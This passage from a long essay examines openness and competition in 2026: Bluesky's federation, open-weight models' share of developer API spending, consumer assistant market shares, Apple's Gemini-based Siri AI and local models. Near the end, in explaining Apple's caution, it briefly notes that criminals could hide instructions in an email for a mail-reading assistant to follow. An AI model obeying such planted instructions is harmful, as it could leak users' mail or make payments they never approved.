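| Relay | Gathers new records into one stream | Bluesky, Blacksky and volunteers |
| App view | Builds timelines and counts | Bluesky, Blacksky and a few small projects |
| Moderation | Labels or hides posts and accounts | Bluesky by default, and users can add other services |
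| Direct messages | Carries private conversations | Bluesky |

Relays used to look like the main obstacle. Whoever runs one decides which data servers it collects from, and *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) calls this choice the protocol's control point for federation. Until a technical change in 2025, a relay also had to keep a copy of the entire network. Afterwards a Bluesky engineer set up a relay for the whole network on a rented server costing $34 a month, as bnewbold.net described in *A Full-Network Relay for $34 a Month*. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) still says that a relay needs substantial computing resources, but that better describes the older design, or a relay whose operator chooses to keep a full copy.

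Blacksky, which the technologist Rudy Fraser started for Black users, keeps such a copy and pays for it largely through donations, as New Public reported. Its data server cost $262 a month, according to the forum discussion *This is what solidarity looks*. If the bill hasn't changed, that is about 0.6 cents a month for each of the 42,637 accounts it hosted in November 2026.

App views are harder to run, since a complete one has to keep up with 3.39 billion posts and 18.82 billion likes. One volunteer ran a simplified version on a ten-year-old computer, according to *Bluesky Report*, and Blacksky has released a full replacement for Bluesky's own app view. People can now use Blacksky's data server, relay and app view and still talk to everyone on Bluesky.

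Few new Bluesky users choose an independent host. In bskycheck's *Bluesky this week* (2026), which covers 9 to 15 November, 4,357 of 138,076 new accounts (about 3 per cent) were on one. The largest independent host, Bridgy Fed, mostly holds copies of Mastodon accounts, so its 97,090 accounts are weak evidence of people leaving Bluesky. Eurosky, a European non-profit, is a better example of independent use, with 9,701 of its 40,302 accounts active on 15 November. W, another European service, had more accounts, but only 857 were active.

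Hosting is cheap and an account works the same way on another host, so cost can't explain why so many users stay where they are. Most probably don't know they could move, or see no reason to. Bresnahan and his co-authors found much the same among people who missed free browser upgrades in the 1990s.

The option to leave is already somewhat useful. In April 2025 Bluesky restricted 72 accounts in Turkey after demands from the authorities, but the restriction worked through its official app, and people could still see the accounts in most independent apps. Users still depend on the company for direct messages and the identity directory, though Bluesky said in September 2025 that it would transfer the directory to an independent Swiss association. Most users have also never saved their own recovery key, so they would need the company's help to move.

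Bluesky's open design hasn't stopped it from losing users. Its mobile app had about 22.1 million monthly users in late 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb data in Lagidze (2026), *Bluesky lost half its active users*. Those figures leave out people who use the website or independent apps, but too few people use the independent apps to explain the fall.

### Price, control of the feed and leaving

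All these services were free to users, so openness could improve their terms but not lower their prices. Developers and researchers benefited most. They can read Bluesky's full public stream without negotiating a contract (*Open Platform Field Experiments*, 2026), while Twitter began charging for much of its data in 2023. Users of closed networks may have benefited indirectly. Threads introduced custom feeds in November 2024, when Bluesky already had them and was gaining about a million users a day. The timing suggests that Meta was responding to a rival, as Microsoft did to Firefox.

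Openness changed who decides what the 1.3 million people in the fediverse see. Administrators there set the rules, and Mastodon shows posts in chronological order. Bluesky users can pick feeds made by others, although the company chooses the default feed. Meta still chooses the default for the 500 million people on Threads.

Independent servers also depend on app stores they don't control. Fedilab, an Android app for Mastodon, left Google Play in mid-November 2026 over Google's new developer registration rules, according to Hof (2026), in *Fediverse Report*. The developer had to persuade the couple of thousand people still using the Play version to install it from somewhere else. The maintainer of another app, Subway Tooter, was considering giving up.

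Federation helped most by making it easier to leave a provider, but mainly for people already on an open network. A Mastodon user can change servers and keep their followers, and a Bluesky user can also keep their posts. People leaving X or Threads still lose touch with anyone who stays, unless that person is on Threads and has turned on federation. Someone who leaves Gmail can still email the same people but has to give them a new address.

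A European proposal, the EU KIDS Act, could leave people with fewer servers to move to. Hof argues that its child-safety rules assume one company controls hosting, sign-up, apps and recommendations, but volunteers running a single server can't control all of these. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports fediverse moderators, has asked for exemptions for small non-profits and volunteer-run services.

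## Open-weight models in the developer market

A company that builds software on a language model can switch models without persuading anyone else to switch, unlike someone leaving a social network. It pays for a model's answers, which are just as useful however many other companies use that model. These companies also choose their own supplier, rather than having a phone maker choose for them. Open-weight models should therefore have a better chance of weakening the largest sellers in this market than anywhere else in AI.

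### How a developer buys model output

A small law firm might use a program that summarises contracts by sending each one to a model through an API. The seller charges one price for the tokens the model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A 500-token summary of a 10,000-token contract cost 1.25 cents for reading and half a cent for writing, plus the cost of any text the model produced while reasoning.

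A firm can buy access to a closed model from its developer or from a cloud company that the developer has licensed. Only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all sold Claude Sonnet 4, at identical prices. Anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight model can sell access to it, and sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek's V3 in 2025.

Those hosts sell nearly the same product. If a million tokens cost each host 20 cents in chips and electricity and one charges 60 cents, another can take its customers by charging 50, and a third can charge 40, until the price barely covers those costs. Most hosts start from the same free software for running models, so a host that finds a cheaper method may not keep its advantage for long. Hosts can still differ in speed and reliability, and some save money by running a compressed copy of the model that may answer slightly worse.

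A model router makes these offers easier to compare by letting a developer send requests to many models through one connection and pay one bill. OpenRouter, the largest, had more than 60 suppliers in November 2025 and charged a 5.5 per cent fee on credit purchases. By default, it spreads requests for a model among that model's hosts and favours the cheaper ones. Routers also publish usage figures, which sellers of closed models rarely do.

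### The savings buyers passed up in 2025

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compares open and closed models using daily records from May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a platform that handled just under 1 per cent of the market. The paper combines OpenRouter's token counts and prices with scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, and LM Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers.

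Closed models carried about 80 per cent of the tokens and took over 95 per cent of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, customers spent about $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the open developer that earned the most. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open models 23 cents, a ratio of eight to one. (A week-by-week comparison in the same paper gives about six to one.)

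The gap in quality was much smaller. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models in use scored 89.6 per cent as high as the closed ones. Closed models usually set each new record, but open models were catching up faster. In the first half of 2024, open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed score on GPQA, and a year later they took 13.

Nagle and Yue then looked for "dominated" closed models, meaning those that an open model beat on both price and test scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was dominated by Alibaba's Qwen 235B, which answered 75 per cent of the GPQA questions correctly against 67 per cent for GPT-4.1, did better on a programming test, and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. GPT-4.1 was still used far more.

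To estimate what such choices cost, they checked every closed model in every week from June to August 2025. If a cheaper open model with a higher score existed that week, they calculated the effect of moving all of the closed model's use to it. Average prices would have fallen by about 70 per cent and average scores would have risen by about 14 per cent. The median saving was 70.6 per cent of spending. They applied that rate to an estimated total market of 35.1 billion dollars for 2025 and got 24.8 billion dollars in forgone savings. Other assumptions about the rate and the size of the market gave between 20.1 and 48.3 billion dollars.

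The estimate depends heavily on the definition of "dominated", which covers only price and test scores. The law firm might pay more for GPT-4.1 because it invents fewer clauses, because OpenAI is easier to hold responsible than a small host, or because the firm has spent months adjusting its instructions to that model. Nagle and Yue list these reasons and say they can't separate them from lack of information. Eastwood adds in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that the 25 billion leaves out the cost of switching. The figure is better read as the value buyers place on everything the tests miss, plus the effect of some buyers' mistakes.

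Some of these choices were probably real mistakes. Nagle and Yue met people who believed that using an open model would expose their company's data to competitors, or that queries to a Chinese model could reach China even when the model ran on their own computers. Others may not have noticed that a better model had been released.

The 24.8 billion estimate also assumes that the whole market behaves like the customers of one router. Nagle and Yue plausibly argue that this makes it too low, because router customers are unusually willing to try alternatives. The calculation holds prices constant too. If most of the market had switched to open models, closed sellers would have cut their prices and hosts would have needed many more chips, so buyers could not all have saved that much at once. Some of the saving was available from newer closed models, such as Google's cheapest ones.

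They also ran the calculation in reverse, estimating that users of open models would have paid between 350 million and 1.23 billion dollars more in total if only closed models had existed. That is the direct saving open models were already providing in 2025, and it is at most 3.5 per cent of spending.

### Open models take the volume

OpenRouter handled 7.18 trillion tokens in the week ending 24 November 2025, when one of its nine most used models was Chinese. In the week ending 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion, and six of the top nine were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six accounted for 53 per cent of its tokens that week.

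Seven of the top ten models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December were Chinese. The leader, a version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, processed 77.8 trillion tokens, more than the other nine combined. Country of origin is only a rough guide to openness, since some Chinese models are closed and Nvidia's Nemotron, also in the top ten, is American and open.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps, runs a smaller router and counts open-weight traffic directly. Each month it reports on the previous month's traffic. The table combines Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) with, for August, Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

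| Month in 2026 | Open weights' share of tokens | Open weights' share of spending | Average price of other tokens, as a multiple of the open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | More than 2.9 |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | More than 9.7 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

The August multiple of 7.8 is the average price per token of closed models divided by that of open models. For every 100 tokens processed and 100 dollars spent, open models accounted for 56 tokens and 14 dollars, or 25 cents a token. Closed models accounted for the other 44 tokens and 86 dollars, or about $1.95 a token. The calculation is valid only if the token and spending shares cover the same traffic.

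The 7.8 figure is also a ratio of average prices, so it doesn't mean that any particular job costs 7.8 times as much on a closed model. Customers give open and closed models different work, and one model may need more tokens than another to finish the same task. In its July figures, Vercel counted only four developers as open (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models), so it counted Alibaba's Qwen and Nvidia's Nemotron as closed. It also valued every request at the developer's list price, which is why Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calls the spending estimated. Vercel also revises past months, and April's 11 per cent had become 13 per cent by the September edition.

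Open models' share of Vercel's tokens kept rising and passed 70 per cent for the first time in the index that heise online (2026) reported on 19 October.

The July figures suggest that buyers mostly bought more tokens rather than collecting the savings Nagle and Yue described. Tokens on Vercel's router grew by 59 per cent that month and spending by 37 per cent. Open models took only 8.6 per cent of that spending, so spending on closed models must have risen by at least a quarter, even though their share fell.

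Google was the clearest loser, falling from nearly 40 per cent of Vercel's tokens in April to 11 per cent in July, while DeepSeek rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter. Much of the change came from personal assistants, where DeepSeek's cheapest model could do work that had gone to Google's cheap models. Anthropic was hardly affected. It had 30 per cent of the tokens and 65 per cent of the spending in July, and 64 per cent of the spending in August.

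Vercel's explanation is that buyers first decide how good a model the job needs, then look for the lowest price among models of that standard. On this account, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Opus were never competing. The first open models to take a meaningful share of spending were Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's.

The best open models save buyers much less than the 2025 averages suggest. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by a little over four months. It considered either kind good enough for tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. Buyers with longer tasks may have a sound reason to pay for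 the closed model, a reason that comparing scores on science quizzes would not reveal.

### What the routers leave out

Router data exclude any company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a contract with Amazon, Microsoft or Google. They also exclude subscriptions, consumer apps and companies that run models on their own computers. Including large companies with direct contracts would probably raise the share of closed models, while including private hosting would raise the share of open ones.

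Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using OpenRouter's figures but rejected them because its user base was limited and the figures were skewed towards models that developers couldn't easily buy elsewhere. Such figures tend to understate the share of models like OpenAI's, which most developers can buy directly.

Spending records suggest more limited adoption. Ramp, a provider of company cards and expense software, found that 6.1 per cent of its American customers that paid for AI in July 2026 paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Even among Vercel's enterprise customers, only about one in eight ran an open-weight model in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), although open models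 had 29 per cent of all tokens that month. A fairly small number of heavy users may account for much of the volume.

Disclosures from the specialist hosts support the opposite conclusion. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, estimates the market mainly from volumes disclosed by three of them, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI, and finds nearly exponential growth. In November 2026 Fireworks announced it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on models its customers had customised. That part of its business alone exceeded OpenRouter's total of 210 trillion a week, or 30 trillion a day. Lambert expects Fireworks' total to be well above 100 trillion a day.

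Customised models and the open models that Amazon and Microsoft host matter for the comparison with 2025 because Nagle and Yue left them out. Lambert thinks the models hosted by Amazon and Microsoft are probably a large part of the market but has seen no figures that separate them from the clouds' other AI sales. The hosts' own numbers are partly marketing, and token counts are a poor guide to revenue because prices differ so much. The business in open models outside the routers is clearly large and growing fast, but its size in dollars is uncertain.

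### Did closed sellers cut their prices?

Baumol's theory predicts that a cheap rival will hold down a dominant seller's prices even if few customers leave. Detecting this effect requires separating it from improvements in chips and software, which have cut the cost of running a model and let every seller charge less. A drop in the average price paid is not enough to show the effect, because the average also falls when customers move to cheaper models.

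The average price customers paid on Vercel's router fell by 13.6 per cent in July and 23.2 per cent in August. When Vercel recalculated the July figure using June's mix of models, the fall disappeared. Customers were paying less because they were choosing cheaper models, and sellers had hardly changed their prices. Nagle and Yue also found that prices within a family of models barely moved in the summer of 2025.

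Anthropic's tokens cost 3.4 times the average of other providers' in June and 4.4 times in July, the month Moonshot released K3. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at twice the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and within two days Astra accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. Open models were not holding down prices at the top of the market. However, Vercel uses list prices, so its data can't show whether large customers negotiated private discounts by threatening to switch to an open model.

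China provides better evidence of an effect. In May 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of its V2 model and sold access for 1 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens read. Within about two weeks Alibaba cut the price of one of its closed models by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its own free. Running costs don't fall that far in two weeks, so DeepSeek's price must have contributed. But ByteDance, which competed with all three companies, had also announced very low prices, and Alibaba and Baidu could use cheap models to win cloud customers. DeepSeek's low price might have set off the same price war even if the company had kept the weights private.

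It is harder to tell whether open models drove price cuts by American firms. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek's R1, at 63 per cent below the earlier price of o1-mini, but it had announced the model a month before R1 came out. In June 2025 it cut the price of o3 by 80 per cent and attributed the cut to improvements in the software that ran the model. Google was already selling a closed rival for less.

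Closed sellers have also responded by adding cheap models without changing their expensive ones. OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano costs about a sixth of the average price on Vercel's router and accounted for 85 per cent of the volume OpenAI gained there in July. When Anthropic released Opus 5 at roughly half the price of its Fable 5, nine out of ten teams using Fable 5 cut back on it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Microsoft responded to Linux netbooks in much the same way. Closed sellers would offer cheap models anyway because they also compete with one another, but open models probably make them cheaper.

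### Whose open models?

If open models only shift business from Google to DeepSeek, power has moved without spreading very far. Longpre and colleagues studied this using records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. To leave out automatic systems, they counted one download per user a day and, for most comparisons, only models less than a year old.

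Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. Then Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights, gave thousands of hobbyists a model to adapt, and the three companies' share fell sharply. Among models created in the year to August 2025, people with no listed affiliation accounted for 33.8 per cent of downloads, international or online groups for 23.8 per cent, China for 17.1 per cent and the United States for 15.8 per cent. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had about 14 per cent, and measures of concentration, which had been falling for years, began to rise again.

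These figures suggest that influence mostly spread, and that the new leaders have much less of it than the old ones did. But download shares are a poor guide to who trained a model. The account with the largest share, 16.4 per cent, belongs to the community around LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. That community converts other developers' models into smaller files, and the ranking appears to credit whoever uploaded a file. Models trained by DeepSeek and Qwen therefore probably made up more than 14 per cent of downloads.

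A download also doesn't show how much anyone used the model. Half of the models downloaded in 2025 had fewer than about 400 million parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. Most of what Longpre and colleagues counted was closer to a hobbyist's image tool or a small program for sorting text than to anything the law firm would use. Use is far more concentrated among developers who pay for tokens. DeepSeek's two leading models accounted for 38 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in the week to 22 November 2026.

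RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* describes Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare exceptions to China's lead in open weights in 2026. DeepSeek's position is still weaker than Google's would be with the same share, because other hosts can sell DeepSeek's models, which limits how much it can raise prices, and it can't withdraw weights it has released. The lead among open models has also changed several times, with MiniMax and Moonshot ahead for a while in late 2025 and early 2026.

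DeepSeek decides what goes into the training, including how the model treats subjects that the Chinese government censors. Others can change that. In February 2025, Perplexity published a version of R1 retrained to answer questions about those subjects, but most hosts sell the original.

### What developers can now refuse

The developer market passed the price test in 2025 and passes it more clearly now. Developers can buy a capable model from several competing hosts at close to the cost of running it. The public benefits from the saving only if the companies that build apps pass it on. The saving also depends on someone continuing to pay for training. RedMonk doubts that developers of open models have a reliable way to earn that money back, and points out that China supports its developers with public funds, including an $8 billion national AI investment fund.

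Licences are another weak point. Moonshot released K3 on stricter terms than K2, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen model, though it released a smaller one under an ordinary open-source licence. A licence that stopped other companies from selling access would remove the competition between hosts that keeps prices low. Like Elasticsearch's licence change, it could not apply to versions already released, but an old model loses value much faster than an old search program. On Vercel's router, 81 per cent of July's tokens went to models that were not available there six months earlier.

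Developers choose their own models, so the largest sellers never had the power over them that Microsoft had over PC makers. Open weights gave developers more choices and made the router a new intermediary. OpenRouter's default settings already influence which host gets a request, although customers can change the settings or go straight to a host. People who use the law firm's program get whichever model the firm has picked.

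Customers on Vercel's router can switch models by changing a single line of code, and many do. Three in four of its larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. Cawley (2026) reported in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that traffic to a typical model halves in about six weeks. In June, export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for three weeks. Its daily volume returned almost exactly to its earlier level once it was available again, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before.

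A developer that switches models keeps its contracts and customer records, while a person who leaves a social network or changes phones often can't keep the equivalent. But the developer may lose the work it has put into adapting to a model. Instructions written for Claude may work badly on GLM, and a company that pays OpenAI to customise a closed model can't take the customised version elsewhere. It can move a customised open-weight model if its contract with the host lets it download that version.

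## Open-weight models and consumer assistants

Software developers choose their own models, but someone who asks their phone about a parking fine gets whichever model the assistant's owner has picked. An open-weight model can reach that person through an app from the company that trained it, inside another company's product, or as a file on their own computer.

### Which assistants people use

The research firm Sensor Tower estimates how many different people use each assistant across its app and website, a measure called True Audience (Huang, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). In May 2026, the latest month with comparable shares, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent (Hale, *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, 2026). DeepSeek, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity each had less than 5 per cent (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini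 and Claude gain ground*, 2026).

The table adds newer counts from OpenAI and Google themselves. OpenAI's appears in Siegler (2026), *Apple Leveraging Apps for AI • ChatGPT vs. Google Search*, and Google's appears in SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

| Assistant | Share of users, May 2026 | Monthly users, May 2026 | Minutes per user per month, 2026 | Company's own newest count |
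|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | More than 1.1 billion | About 215 | 1.2 billion a week, November 2026 |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 662 million | 100 | 1 billion a month, August 2026 |
| Claude | 10.3% | 245 million | 120 | |

Google announced more than 750 million monthly Gemini users in February (Fortune, 2026), but Sensor Tower estimated 662 million three months later. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which probably double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini.

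ChatGPT's share fell from 65.3 per cent in December 2024 to 52.8 per cent a year later, according to Digital Applied (2026). Its user base kept growing, but its rivals grew faster.

### Open models under other names

These shares are counted by app name, not by the model behind the app, so they can hide a lot of open-weight use. Meta AI, for example, ran on Meta's open-weight Llama models, and Meta put it into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. In May 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it had a billion monthly users. Sensor Tower's figure of under 5 per cent probably leaves out most people who used it inside those apps.

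One of the world's most widely used assistants ran on open weights, and its users had little reason to notice. In April 2026 Meta began moving it to Muse Spark, a closed model, but people still reached it through the same button in the same apps.

Smaller companies also build on open models. Perplexity based its Sonar search model on Llama, and the Brave browser's assistant, Leo, has used several open models. Their users mostly see the company's own brand.

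DeepSeek's app is the best-known assistant from a developer that publishes its models' weights. In January 2025 it reached the top of Apple's US App Store, though DeepSeek had no phone or operating system of its own and no existing audience to promote it to. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Huang. But DeepSeek's monthly app users in the United States fell 23 per cent in a year, according to Similarweb figures in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

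People who use DeepSeek's own app don't benefit directly from the open weights, because the app sends their questions to DeepSeek's servers. The weights matter when the app is a problem, because other companies can run the model themselves. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data that January, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Perplexity was already running R1 on its own servers, so Italians could still use the model without going through DeepSeek.

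### How much distribution explains

Huang links Gemini's growth, particularly in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea, to its place in Android and Google's other services. That is plausible, but Google controlled Android just as firmly in 2024, when Gemini was far behind. Since then, Google has begun replacing its older Assistant on Android phones with Gemini, and the product itself has changed. Google counted 450 million monthly Gemini users in July 2025 and 650 million that October, after it released a popular image editor called Nano Banana.

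Fortune, citing Similarweb data, reported that visits to Gemini's website rose by 28 per cent in December 2025, while visits to ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6 per cent. A preinstalled app can't account for much of the change in website visits.

Distribution also seems to bring in people who use an assistant lightly. Multiplying Sensor Tower's monthly users by its minutes per user gives ChatGPT about 71 per cent of the time spent on the three leading assistants and Gemini about 20 per cent. This estimate is rough because the minutes and user counts may not cover exactly the same people. Gemini's user count gives equal weight to someone who holds down a button to set a timer and someone who uses the assistant for an hour a day.

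Claude's share in the United States rose from 4.4 per cent to nearly 14 per cent in the year to May 2026, without an operating system or a social network to distribute it.

Microsoft's Copilot is the clearest case against the view that defaults explain which assistants people use. It came with Windows, and from 2024 many new PCs had a keyboard key that opened it. It ran mostly on OpenAI's models, so comparing it with ChatGPT is close to comparing two ways of distributing the same models. Similarweb estimated that Copilot's website received about 1 per cent of visits to the main AI chat sites in January 2026, and ChatGPT's about 64 per cent.

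That figure leaves out people who use Copilot inside Windows, Edge or Office. Microsoft has usually combined its Copilots in a single number, such as the 100 million monthly users it announced in July 2025, so Copilot's share within Windows is unknown. The Similarweb data in The Next Web also show that the number of US users of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31 per cent in a year, but many people open that app to find documents, since it used to be the Office app. In March 2026 Microsoft said it would remove some Copilot buttons from Windows programs, which suggests that users had not taken to them.

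Windows users could open ChatGPT in a browser, and almost all of them had heard of it, so Copilot had the same difficulty competing with it that Microsoft's Edge has had competing with Chrome.

Meta has since tested how much promotion can help a new assistant attract users. It launched Muse, which carries out tasks for users, in the United States and Canada on 8 September 2026. Americans downloaded it 10.2 million times in 40 days, according to Sensor Tower data in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, but the app was then available only for iPhones, and people could already use ChatGPT on its website.

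IT之家's *Meta AI助手Muse上线40天美国下载量破千万，仅11款应用曾达成该纪录* (2026) reported that Meta promoted Muse inside apps with 3.6 billion daily users and spent 39 per cent of its October advertising budget on it. After a week, 30 per cent of American users were still opening Muse, compared with an average of 19 per cent for rival assistants, so advertising alone doesn't explain its early success. Meta's audience gave Muse a very fast start, but it had only 2.5 million daily users in mid-October and is not yet close to ChatGPT.

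### Siri changes its supplier

Apple has used outside models in Siri twice. From December 2024, Siri could pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agreed. OpenAI later described the arrangement in court papers as "dramatically underperforming", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits ChatGPT in Siri was ‘dramatically underperforming’*. Elon Musk's xAI had sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, arguing that the deal shut out other assistants. OpenAI therefore had a reason to play down the arrangement, since a deal that hardly anyone used would have done little harm.

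The statement is still believable because ChatGPT was not the default in Siri. Siri answered first, Apple decided when to offer ChatGPT, and anyone who wanted ChatGPT could open the ChatGPT app.

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next models on Gemini. In their joint statement, Apple called Google's technology the most capable foundation for its own models (Google, 2026). The companies did not disclose a price, but The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* cites reports of about a billion dollars a year for a custom model with some 1.2 trillion parameters.

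The result, Siri AI, reached the public as a beta in autumn 2026. It is a different product from Google's Gemini assistant (Lovejoy, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, 2026). Apple chooses its name, its instructions and the apps it can use. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers (Bloomberg Government, *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). Google has confirmed that it gets no data about Apple's users, according to AppleInsider (2026). Apple's June announcement of Siri AI did not mention Google.

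Apple's most capable cloud model runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under Apple's privacy system, according to Entrepreneur India's *WWDC 2026* (2026). Olson (2026) warns in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that this dependence could give Google leverage over Apple. Apple has already replaced OpenAI, so it can probably replace Google too, though moving a heavily customised assistant to another model would take time.

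The payments between the two companies suggest that Apple has the stronger position. Google paid Apple about 20 billion dollars in 2022, mostly to be the default search engine in Safari. Apple reportedly pays Google a twentieth of that for the model behind Siri. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because search brings in advertising revenue and a model does not, but they show that access to iPhone owners can be worth much more than the technology they use.

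Open weights seem to have offered Apple nothing it lacked. A company of its size could negotiate for a customised model and strict control of its users' data, which are among the main things open weights offer everyone else. A billion dollars is also about a quarter of one per cent of Apple's annual revenue, so a free model would have saved it little. The agreement concentrates the market in one respect, since Google's models now power the built-in assistants on both iPhones and most Android phones.

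### Permission to act

Assistants are starting to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The driver with the parking fine might ask one to find the council's email, draft an appeal and put the deadline in the calendar. To do this, it needs access to the driver's email and calendar, and perhaps a way to pay.

On an iPhone, the operating system keeps each app's data separate. An independent assistant can ask for permission to use the calendar, contacts and photos, but it cannot read Apple's Mail or Messages. If the user's email provider allows it, the assistant can ask the user to sign in and then fetch the mail over the internet. According to Apple (2026), its own assistant, Siri AI, can search messages, emails and photos directly, answer questions about what is on the screen and carry out actions in apps.

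| What the assistant needs | Siri AI on an iPhone | Independent assistant on an iPhone | Open model on the user's own PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| To open with the side button | Yes | Only where the law requires it, as in Japan | Does not apply |
| Mail and messages | Yes | Only through an online connection to the provider | Whatever the user lets it read |
| The screen | Yes | When the user shares it | Yes, if the user installs a tool for it |
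| Actions in other apps | Through Apple's App Intents | Mostly through each service's own online connection | By controlling the PC |

App Intents is Apple's system for telling the phone what an app can do. A taxi company, for example, writes a short description of an action, such as changing a pickup address, and lists the information the action requires. When a customer makes a request, Siri AI finds a matching action, fills in the details and has the app carry it out.

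At first Siri AI could handle only the kinds of action Apple had defined. On 3 November 2026 Apple released a preview that lets any app offer its own actions (Tsai 2026, *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*). Developers can also add "skills", text files that explain how to combine several actions into one task. People often no longer have to name the app. For example, if a taxi is on its way, Siri AI can work out that "change the ride address" refers to that journey.

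That is convenient for users, and it gives Apple more influence over which company gets their business. When someone with three taxi apps asks for a taxi without naming one, Apple's software has to pick one or ask which to use.

Apple also sets the conditions. Siegler expects it to check these actions when developers submit their apps to the App Store. The preview has daily limits, and Apple plans to charge for heavier use, according to Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026). Siri AI is still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, so one developer Tsai quotes called the announcement "vaguely insulting."

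Developers have good reasons to accept these terms. *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (2026) warns that Siri can't reach an app without App Intents. That is slightly too strong, because Siri AI can also read the screen, which the programmer Simon Willison thinks spares developers from writing special code (Willison, 2026). But reading an app's screen is less useful than acting in the app, for example by ordering a taxi.

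Other assistants don't get the same access. Tkachenko (2025) complained in *It's time for more Siri openness in the Apple ecosystem* that Apple shuts out developers who build their own assistants. Tkachenko works for MacPaw, which was building one, but the complaint still describes the problem well. Apple lets developers switch between its own model, Gemini and Claude inside their apps with one line of code, but it keeps the system-wide assistant for itself.

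Apple has reason to be cautious. Criminals could target an assistant that can read mail and make payments by hiding instructions in an email for it to follow. But Siri AI faces the same risk, and a rule that gives only Apple's assistant full access protects Apple's business as well as its customers. Apple could instead give full access to any assistant that meets its security requirements.

Some of the skills may help its competitors anyway. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whom Tsai also quotes, pointed out that other agents, such as Claude, could use the same text files. Those agents would still need a way to operate the app.

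App owners can also block assistants. Meta barred general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT from WhatsApp in January 2026, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over an assistant that shops on Amazon's site. Siegler notes, though, that using an assistant in place of a company's own app doesn't seem to be taking off so far.

### Running an open assistant

Most of these rules don't apply to an open model running on the user's own computer. Free programs such as LM Studio and Ollama download the weights and provide a chat window. Nobody else can see the questions or charge for them.

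Memory limits which open models people can run on their own devices. A compressed model needs roughly half a byte for each parameter, so one with 8 billion parameters takes about 4 gigabytes, and one with 20 billion about 10. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold either. DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need about 336 gigabytes, which is more than almost any home computer has. The open models that come close to the best closed ones are therefore mostly too large to run at home, and phones have even less memory. Apple's most advanced on-device model runs only on recent devices, and on iPads and Macs it requires at least 12 gigabytes of memory.

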